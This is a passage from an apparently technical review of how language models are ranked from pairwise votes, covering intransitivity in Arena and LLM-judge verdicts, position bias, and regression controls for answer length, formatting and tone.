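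In the 2025 data, similar wording predicts decisive votes so well that the family labels add almost nothing to the prediction. In the 2024 votes that include the answers, the labels still improve the prediction after controlling for any measure of similarity. In both years, similarity of wording and formatting predicts decisiveness better than similarity of meaning. This fits the idea that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, though models from one family also share training, which may affect the votes in other ways.

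None of this changes the leaderboard much, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting the 2023–24 scores for family relations moves the average model by 2.2 Elo points and the most affected one by 8. No model moves more than three places, and no two models from the same family swap order.

### Where cycles come from

Cycles can arise even if every voter obeys the product rule. For example, three equally large groups of voters might rank three models differently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. If each voter prefers a model to the next one down by 4 to 1, the product rule implies that they prefer the top model to the bottom one by 16 to 1. The first and third groups then choose A over B 80% of the time and the second group 6% of the time, so A beats B in 55% of all votes. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A in 55% of votes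 too.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. They also offer evidence that human voters divide in this way, though on a moral question rather than on chatbot answers. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. According to the fitted model, 59% of comparisons followed an ordering that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% followed one that protected lawful, high-status people at the expense of those groups.

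The clearest sign that Arena voters have different preferences is that rankings differ between languages. Moondra and colleagues describe this heterogeneity as strong, partly because opposing votes on the same pair of models cancel 72% of all decisive votes. But voters with identical tastes could produce the same figure if chance affected their choices. When one model wins 64 votes out of 100, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, which removes 72 votes. The rankings for separate languages also predict votes much better than the overall ranking does, but Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it. In that test, the rankings based on the fewest votes would predict better than the overall ranking even if language made no difference.

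Prompts can produce cycles in the same way as voters. The arithmetic in the example would be the same if the three groups were coding, prose and translation prompts, all judged by identical voters. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that related models do better or worse than expected on the same topics, as they would if they shared strengths. But giving each model a separate score for each topic did not remove the extra decisiveness between related models. In the 2025 data the multipliers rose, to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for same-lab models. Differences between broad topics therefore can't explain the effect, although differences between prompts on the same topic still might.

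An experiment with language-model judges gives some support to that possibility. Bakshi and colleagues showed the judges three answers at a time and found that adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original. Pooled over prompts, the shift in log-odds was 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the shift was 0.03 and the interval included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift, so differences between prompts probably explain part of the pooled result but not all of it.

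Xing proposes uneven attention as the source of intransitivity, with voters noticing some differences more easily than others. The excess on coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort, fits this explanation but is not statistically significant. Votes between related models seem to count against a simple version of the idea, in which similar answers are harder to tell apart. Votes between near-copies should then be closer to even than the scores predict, but they are more one-sided. Attention could still vary in other ways. For example, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were less decisive when the two answers differed greatly in length.

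We can't determine from Arena's votes how much each source contributes, because almost every prompt gets only one vote. That vote doesn't show whether different people would disagree about the same two answers, or whether the same person would choose consistently among three models on one prompt.

### Models that allow cycles

If one score per model can't describe the votes, we can give each model more than one number. *Multidimensional Elo*, developed for comparing game-playing programs, keeps the ordinary score and adds a short list of numbers, which we can picture as a position on a plane. The log-odds of A beating B are then the difference in their scores plus a term that depends on both positions and changes sign when we swap A and B. For three models spaced evenly around a circle, this term favours each one over the next by the same amount. If that amount is 58.6 points, the term equals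 the remainder in the worked example, and multidimensional Elo reproduces all three win rates.

A general preference model uses only the position term, without a separate score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that this has a drawback. However many dimensions the positions have, as long as the number is fixed, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with another contestant that beats every member of it. They therefore put the score back:

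log-odds of A over B = (A's score − B's score) + cyclic term(A, B)

Huang and colleagues apply this equation to individual answers rather than whole models, and use a neural network to score the answers. They report that the full equation is more accurate than either of its parts alone on RewardBench 2, which tests how well such networks pick the better answer. The gain was 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model.

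Chawla and colleagues fit up to five complete sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each comparison, their model picks one set at random, with fixed probabilities, and uses it to choose the winner. Each set also has its own probability that a coin toss decides the winner instead. Each set gives a consistent ordering, so cycles appear only when the sets are mixed. On held-out pairs, this model matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases. But the choices came from seven language models that had compared the same jokes, cities, isotopes and moral dilemmas many times, which gives far more information per pair than Arena has.

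Tests on Arena votes have found less evidence of intransitivity. Bakshi and colleagues tested a general preference model with four parameters per language model, along with other flexible models that must learn from the votes which pairs depart from what single scores predict. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, in thousandths of a natural log unit. Plain Bradley–Terry scores with ties had a loss of about 1,050 per vote. The flexible models reduced this by at most 0.2, and they did worse than plain scores on pairs absent from the fit.

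Bakshi and colleagues' own correction, which adds only six parameters for family relations, improved predictions on randomly held-out votes from 2023–24 by 0.96 units, of which 0.91 came from predicting ties better. In that dataset, the multipliers also improved predictions of which of two related models wins. When Bakshi and colleagues fixed the correction on the earlier votes and applied it to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was 0.14 units, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, so the test was inconclusive.

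The product rule could fail and still leave gains this small, because log loss is insensitive to errors near even odds. For two models 87 points apart, getting the gap wrong by 10% raises the log loss by only about 0.3 units per vote. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using one score per model adds 0.0013 bits of loss per decisive vote, or 0.9 of the same units. Even knowing the true log-odds of every pair would gain no more than that on those votes. A flexible model has to estimate hundreds of extra parameters from the votes, and the errors in those estimates easily cancel a gain that small.

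The successes of Huang and colleagues and of Chawla and colleagues concern individual answers and heavily repeated comparisons, so they do not conflict with this result. Bakshi and colleagues did not test a mixture of several orderings on Arena votes, so that approach might still do better there. For now, someone who wants ratings from Arena votes has little reason to replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows cycles.

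### The size and direction of the effect

The same estimate of lost information can be converted into a misfit in Elo points. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the loss in nats is about one eighth of the average squared remainder. A loss of 0.0009 nats therefore corresponds to a typical remainder of 0.085 in log-odds, or about 15 Elo points.

The larger datasets allow a rough check. Bakshi and colleagues report that the variance of results around their predictions was 1.71 times what chance would produce in 2023–24, and 1.13 times in 2025. Pairs averaged about 430 decisive votes in the first period and about 90 in the second. Given these vote counts, both ratios imply roughly 14 points of real misfit per pair, part of which may come from changes in voters over time.

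This misfit has no consistent direction between unrelated models, since direct and implied gaps agree on average. If two unrelated models are 100 points apart on the leaderboard, their ratings predict a win rate of 64%, and a misfit of 15 points would make the actual rate 62% or 66%. If they are 20 points apart, a misfit somewhat larger than usual could make the lower-rated model win more often. Arena's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

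The ratings make the gap between relatives smaller than it is in direct votes. On held-out votes from 2023–24, plain scores made the log-odds between relatives about 9% too small. The error is smaller than the multipliers might suggest, because most related pairs come from different generations, where the effect is weakest, and because votes between relatives also help determine the scores. At a typical gap of about half a log-odds unit, a 10% error changes the predicted win rate by only one percentage point. The error is much larger for some pairs. For example, plain scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance against yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive battles.

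A developer who wants to know whether users prefer a new version to the old one should therefore collect votes that compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes gave an estimate of the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were, unless the calculation included the multiplier.

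When two models are related, a rating gap that comes mostly from battles with unrelated opponents may be closer to their gap in task success than the larger gap in their direct votes is. Related models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which widens the direct gap between them even under a perfect judge. In the earlier example of two models with similar training, this widened the gap by a factor of 1.23, close to the multiplier for two sizes of one model.

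Intransitivity in human votes is too small to explain a large compression of ratings. If rating gaps are half as large as the gaps in task success, the cause must be something that affects pairs of models more evenly, such as judges becoming generally less able to tell better answers from worse ones.

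## Testing language-model judges for intransitivity

Language-model judges allow a cleaner test of intransitivity than Arena, where almost every prompt gets only one vote. The same judge can compare A with B, B with C and A with C on a single prompt, in both orders, and repeat every comparison. If its verdicts conflict, the cause can't be a change of voter or prompt.

### Contradictions on a single prompt

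Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, judged answers from 20 models, ranging from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o. The researchers recorded the probability each judge assigned to each answer being better, and averaged it over two calls in each order.

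The hard measure of intransitivity is the percentage of prompts on which the three comparisons contradict one another. A probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, so the contradictions include both full cycles and cases such as A beating B while C ties with both.

Their soft measure captures how far the probabilities depart from the product rule. It predicts each pair's log-odds from the other two pairs:

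predicted log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

Xu and colleagues turn this prediction into a probability q and compare it with the observed probability p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is zero when p and q are equal and never exceeds 0.69:

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

soft measure = (JSD for A and B + JSD for B and C + JSD for A and C) / 3

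The formula printed in the paper reverses the sign of the predicted log-odds. The calculation probably used the correct sign, since the reversed sign would give far larger values for pooled win rates than the paper reports.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, hard measure | Without the tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard measure | Without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
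| One ahead of two close ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close ones ahead of a third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The soft measure ranges from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo, again highest when all three models are close, and stays near 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Full cycles are rare with both judges, compared with the 25% of prompts on which a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one. Most contradictions involve a tie, and some of these are reasonable. A judge that notices only differences above a certain size may find A and B equal, B and C equal, and A better than C. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found this kind of contradiction in 4% to 29% of triples when six newer judges ranked school texts and student essays. Full cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge.

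Much higher rates in the literature usually reflect a different measure. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. They draw an arrow between each pair of answers, or a two-way arrow if the judge's verdict changes with the order. They then calculate the share of answers that are on a loop of arrows, leaving out groups in which all the answers tie. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst changes when their order is swapped. That one change puts all seven answers on a loop, so the prompt scores 100%.

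### Pooled win rates

Contradictions on single prompts largely cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged over all 805 prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the 20 models' win rates contained no cycle. But when they used one call per comparison, in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The milder kind of intransitivity remains. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own answers won 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. By the product rule, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The leads around this loop add up to 33 Elo points, and the soft measure for the three models is about 0.0010. The soft measure averages 0.0004 over all sets of three models, which corresponds to a total lead around the loop of roughly 20 points. If the errors of different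 pairs are unrelated, that means a misfit of about 12 points per pair, close to the 15 estimated for human votes on Arena. Some of the 12-point misfit is due to chance in the choice of prompts.

### A preference for the first answer

Many judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Xu and colleagues split the prompts according to whether swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in any of the three comparisons. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close models, it picked the same winners in both orders on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts showed a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, swapping the order changed at least one winner on more than 96% of prompts.

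Position bias is therefore present in almost every contradiction, but it may not have caused them all. When answers are close in quality, a judge is more likely both to change its verdict when their order is swapped and to contradict itself for other reasons. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and shifts in the judge's criteria both cause contradictions. The evidence for shifting criteria is weak in this test because it comes from very few prompts.

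Averaging over both orders prevents position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose the same position wins in both orders on a share L of prompts, and model A wins on a share p of the rest. Each model gets half the wins on the first group, so A's average win rate is L/2 + (1 − L)p.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, provide realistic values for L from tests of twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of decisions, and whichever came second in 4.2%, which makes L about 19%. L was 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The next table applies these values to three hypothetical gaps.

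| A's share without position bias | True gap | Gap at L = 3% | Gap at L = 19% | Gap at L = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 68 | 57 | 35 |
| 75% | 191 | 183 | 149 | 90 |
| 90% | 382 | 358 | 267 | 150 |

Large gaps shrink most, as they do with a judge who sometimes guesses, and at L = 49% no gap can exceed about 195 points. Real judges depart from this pattern because their position bias is stronger on close pairs, so small gaps may shrink at least as much as large ones. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped on 96% of the text pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs.

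Discarding the comparisons in which the two orders disagree can restore the true gap if the judge's other verdicts would be the same on every run. If the verdicts vary by chance from call to call, discarding exaggerates the gap. For example, a judge with no position bias that prefers A in 75% of calls will choose A twice in 56% of cases and B twice in 6%, so the odds in favor of A rise from 3 to 9 and the gap doubles from 191 points to 382.

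### Dependence on the baseline model

A benchmark with a single baseline never compares most pairs of models directly, so it uses the product rule to infer the gaps between them. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same rank.

Intransitivity is only part of the reason the choice of baseline matters. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 difficult or creative prompts, most of which come from Arena. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compare with one another. Very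 weak baselines have the same problem, and mid-ranked models worked best.

The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured agreement with Arena's ranking using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. When judges compared all pairs, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of five judges. For a given judge, it differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines.

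Once the benchmark had around 600 prompts, a ranking that used a typical baseline agreed with Arena about as well as a ranking based on all pairs. Sampling noise therefore explains much of the usual disagreement between baselines, though rankings that used o3 as the baseline still agreed with Arena much less, however many prompts they used.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The obvious remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry regression turns the results into ratings. Xu and colleagues also propose a schedule called SWIM, which works like a binary search and needs fewer comparisons. The judge compares each new model first with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the opponent whose current rating is nearest to the new model's, for about log₂ M opponents among M models.

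The table gives the number of judge calls for 20 models and 805 prompts, with one call per order.

| Method | Judge calls | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline, one order | 15,295 | AlpacaEval's ranking orders 17 of 190 pairs differently from Arena |
| One baseline, both orders | 30,590 | 17% to 44% fewer contradictions with GPT-4-Turbo than in random order |
| SWIM, both orders | 104,650 | Nearly the same agreement with Arena as all pairs |
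| All pairs, both orders | 305,900 | 13 of 190 pairs ordered differently from Arena |
| Judge's output probabilities | No extra calls | Contradictions fall from 15.2% to 4.4% of groups of answers |
| Filtered training data | About 147,000, once | Answers on a loop fall from 64% to 50% |

The figures of 17 and 13 pairs apply after a correction for answer length. A round-robin takes ten times as many calls as a single baseline with both orders and puts four more pairs in Arena's order. Adding a twenty-first model would take 1,610 calls with one baseline, 8,050 with SWIM and 32,200 with a round-robin. Swapping the order made GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradictions slightly more frequent because most of its averaged preferences ended up near 50%.

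If the provider reveals the judge's probabilities, they can be used at no extra cost. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest sum. The usual method records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. With Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of contradictions fell from 15.2% to 4.4%, but part of the drop comes from having fewer ties, which were involved in most contradictions. The method also matched the reference verdicts 1 to 7 percentage points more often, which is better evidence that the judgments improved.

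In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that averaging over a judge's possible verdicts was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. The benefit depends on having the judge answer without reasoning first. When GPT-4o compared pairs, reasoning reduced the average spread of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving almost no variation to average over.

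This may explain an odd result in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason made its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, yet contradictions among the three close models rose from 68 to 153. If reasoning makes every verdict nearly certain, two opposite verdicts average to almost 50%, which falls within the tie band and counts as a tie. A checklist of criteria reduced the contradictions slightly, from 68 to 64.

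Yu and colleagues addressed intransitivity when training a judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers of 14 models, removed the roughly 20% of its verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ranking, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Agreement with human verdicts rose by only 0.6%, so most of the gain was in consistency.

### Instructions, repeated runs and ties

A rating also depends on how the researcher questions the judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed, along with the answers from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders under eight sets of instructions.

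Repeating the default setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The changes went in both directions, so the candidate's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by only about one point. Different instructions changed more outcomes but didn't always move the score more. For example, criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes but moved the score by half a point.

Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning lowered the candidate's score from 53.45 to 49.36. If we read these scores as win rates, the candidate went from 24 Elo points ahead of the baseline to 4 points behind. The tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. More ties alone would pull the score towards 50 but not past it, so the candidate must also have lost more wins than the baseline did. This setup also dropped several other instructions, so Yorke does not attribute the change to the missing reasoning alone.

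Tie rates this high are unusual for machine judges, and many of these ties come from combining verdicts from two presentation orders. In single calls, judges declare far fewer ties than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called a tie in 72% of judgments about truthfulness and 14% of those about overall quality. Some judges almost never called a tie, even where the annotators usually did. On the safety of answers in Yoruba, three of these judges matched the annotators only 6% of the time because they nearly always picked a winner.

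When a judge has to choose between equally good answers, its choice acts like a style term if it has a consistent preference and like a coin toss otherwise. Strong judges may well have a consistent preference, since they tend to make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another but not with the annotators in 8.9% of comparisons, and in most of these they preferred one answer where the annotators saw a tie.

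### How closely judges reproduce human ratings

In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 2,000 Arena battles among 20 models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the verdicts. With their best setup, a model's rating differed from its human-based rating by 54 Elo points on average. Each model had between 100 and 200 battles, so chance alone would produce an average error of roughly 20 to 40 points.

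If errors for different models are independent, the average error in the gap between two models is larger, about 76 points. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to order the leading models on Arena, whose ratings are closer together than that. The method appeals to developers because it is cheap. Lushtaku and colleagues rate a new model from about 1,000 judged battles against models that people have already rated, so the cost does not grow with the number of models in the ranking.

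The size of these gaps depends partly on a constant that Lushtaku and colleagues chose. Their judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and they convert the scores into a probability:

log-odds that A is better = 0.3 × (A's score − B's score)

If A's answers always score one point higher than B's, a constant of 0.3 gives A a lead of 0.3 in log-odds, or 52 Elo points. A constant of 0.6 would double the lead to 104 points. If the regression used only the winner of each battle, A would win every time and the estimated gap would have no upper limit. Using probabilities instead considerably reduced the error against human ratings, but the scale of the gaps still depends on the constant.

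Agreement on single battles is low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.17 for the general-purpose judges. People don't do much better, though. When the researchers judged 200 prompts themselves, their kappa with the original voters was 0.2.

### Stronger judges and consistent mistakes

Stronger judges are usually more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and counted how often a judge's verdict failed to reverse when the two answers were swapped. They also counted the smallest number of verdicts that would need to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When all six answers came from the same model, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent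 on 33% of pairs in complex tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, so current models may do better.

Brocai and Becker also found fewer contradictions in the larger model of each family. However, larger models do not always show less position bias. When the order of two student essays was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict 73% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano did so 79% of the time.

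The two studies seem to disagree about whether consistency predicts accuracy. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their ranking-consistency measure and performance on RewardBench 2. Across twelve combinations of judge and text collection, Brocai and Becker found a correlation of −0.61 between contradictions and ranking accuracy, but it was not statistically significant. The first result concerns accuracy on individual choices, while the second concerns accuracy in ordering a whole set of texts. Mistakes on close pairs reduce accuracy on individual choices but hardly affect the overall order.

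Brocai and Becker found that consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90. Errors on such pairs also compress ratings the most. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of text pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%, yet the two models ranked the texts about equally accurately.

A fully transitive judge can still be wrong, for example if it favours a style that one model always uses. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced hardly any full cycles, even though the position of the answers affected its judgments far more than their quality did. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases decided the winner once averaging had removed the effect of position. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve cases.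 An 11-point advantage would turn an otherwise even contest into a lead of 78 Elo points. If that advantage were the same in log-odds against every opponent, no test for intransitivity would detect it.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Feng and colleagues found that panels were up to 15% more consistent, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote of the five best judges agreed with people slightly less than the best judge alone did.

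Length is probably the most important of these fixed preferences. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. Before correction for length, AlpacaEval ordered 35 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Arena. The round-robin tournament reduced this number to 30, but keeping the same single baseline and correcting for length reduced it to 17.

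## Separating style and length from correctness

Like machine judges, Arena's voters tend to favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer answer would match 57% of human votes on Arena. In *RSI Arena*, where people compared chat models that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Better models may also write longer answers, so these figures don't show how many votes were due to length itself. Researchers can try to separate the effect of length from that of model quality with a regression that includes measurements of the answers as well as the names of the models.

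### Adding style to the regression

Arena's developers introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They count four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they calculate the relative difference between the two answers:

relative difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

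Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a relative difference of 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The developers then rescale each feature so that its standard deviation over all battles is 1, and add the four features to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds of A over B = A's score − B's score + sum of (style coefficient × rescaled difference)

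The regression estimates the models' scores and the style coefficients together, so the gap between two models' scores predicts the votes when their answers match on all four style features. The length coefficient depends on whether models do better than usual against a given opponent when their answers are longer than usual for that pairing. A model that always writes long, good answers does not by itself raise this coefficient, because each model has its own score.

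| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Each coefficient is a change in natural log-odds per standard deviation. A length coefficient of 0.249 therefore corresponds to 43 Elo points, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to 56%. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the two features explain some of the same votes.

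Other groups of voters can have different tastes. *RSI Arena* used the same features and estimated a coefficient of 0.294 for lists in its first round of voting, more than nine times Arena's. Its length coefficient was 0.169 in that round and 0.394 in the second. Both length estimates have wide intervals because each round had only about a thousand votes. Anyone who runs a voting site should therefore estimate these coefficients from its own votes instead of using Arena's.

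### What doubling the length is worth

If A's answer is twice as long as B's, the relative difference is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. Converting this into Elo points requires the standard deviation of the relative difference, which LMSYS did not give. The next table uses three plausible values. Its second column shows how many times longer one answer is than the other when the relative difference equals one standard deviation.

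| Assumed standard deviation | Length ratio at one standard deviation | Advantage of doubling | Win rate in an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 58 points | 58% |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 48 points | 57% |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 36 points | 55% |

An answer twice as long thus gains roughly 50 points, about the same as the spread among the top fifty models on Arena in May 2026. The gain levels off as the difference in length grows. With a standard deviation of 0.30, an answer ten times as long gains 118 points, and the gain can never exceed 144.

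### Which models moved

When LMSYS controlled for style and length in August 2024, several small models no longer ranked among much larger ones. Arena gave the same rank to models whose scores it could not reliably separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
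| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eighth when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to eleventh when it also controlled for formatting. Claude 3 Opus gained two places with the length control and six with both controls. The regression's formatting coefficients are small compared with the one for length, but small coefficients can move a model several places when ratings are close. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Grok-2 mini dropped from fifth to thirteenth.

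The effect of controlling for style and length depends on the kind of task. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which collects programmers' choices between code completions, controlled for length and response time and found that its tiers of models hardly changed.

Arena's main leaderboard now uses style control by default. In August 2025, however, Arena used ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for its search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently and it was still studying the difference.

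### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the answer's tone as controls. A Google model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient hardly changed, at 0.238, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero. Positive tones had small positive coefficients, while neutral and negative tones had negative ones.

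Tone looks more important in the raw results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, a lead of 98 Elo points. But this comparison doesn't account for which models wrote the answers, and models that write very positive answers may also be better in other ways. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users asked the models to insult them.

With these controls, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had already caused a dispute by entering a version of the Llama model on Arena that differed from the one it released. Press reports put the experimental version second and the released version 32nd. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version lacked the experimental version's tuning, "so it's further down". *The Leaderboard Illusion*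 (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the wider practice of testing models privately on Arena and publishing only selected scores.

The experimental version's fall under sentiment control suggests that it won some of its votes because of style. The thirty-place difference between the two versions does not measure how many, because their answers may also have differed in substance.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

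Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar regression on a machine judge in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They predicted the judge's verdicts from the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of each prompt for the baseline model. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

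Models were asked to be as concise or as detailed as possible, to test how easily a developer could game the benchmark. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, whose standard answers also served as the baseline.

| Instruction | Raw win rate | Raw gap | Controlled win rate | Controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | −211 points | 41.9% | −57 points |
| None | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
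| Be detailed | 64.3% | +102 points | 51.6% | +11 points |

One sentence of instructions could thus move the same model's rating by 313 Elo points, and the control reduced this to 68. Across all models tested, the relative spread between the three sets of instructions fell from 25% to 10%. The remaining loss from being concise may reflect worse answers, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

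A developer could exploit a length control by making a model shorten its answers on prompts it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute such losses to the model before length.

The control also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking included whatever advantage voters gave to long answers. The better match therefore suggests that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favored long answers more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking was a better measure of correctness.

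LMSYS cited this work when it added style control to Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) then applied Arena's version to the verdicts of Arena-Hard's model judge, measuring formatting by its density in the answer. Length again had the largest effect.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a voting site that interrupts users' ordinary conversations to ask whether they prefer the next answer from their current model or from another one. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer led by 210 Elo points on decisive votes, before any adjustment for which models wrote the answers.

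Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time. Together, these controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have associated the wait with more careful thought. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh when the ranking controlled for loading time alone. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the control removed some of the credit for that improvement along with any effect of the wait.

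Scale AI has a commercial interest in the companies whose models it ranks. It does not share the votes behind the rankings with outsiders, so other researchers can't refit the regression with different controls.

### When length carries content

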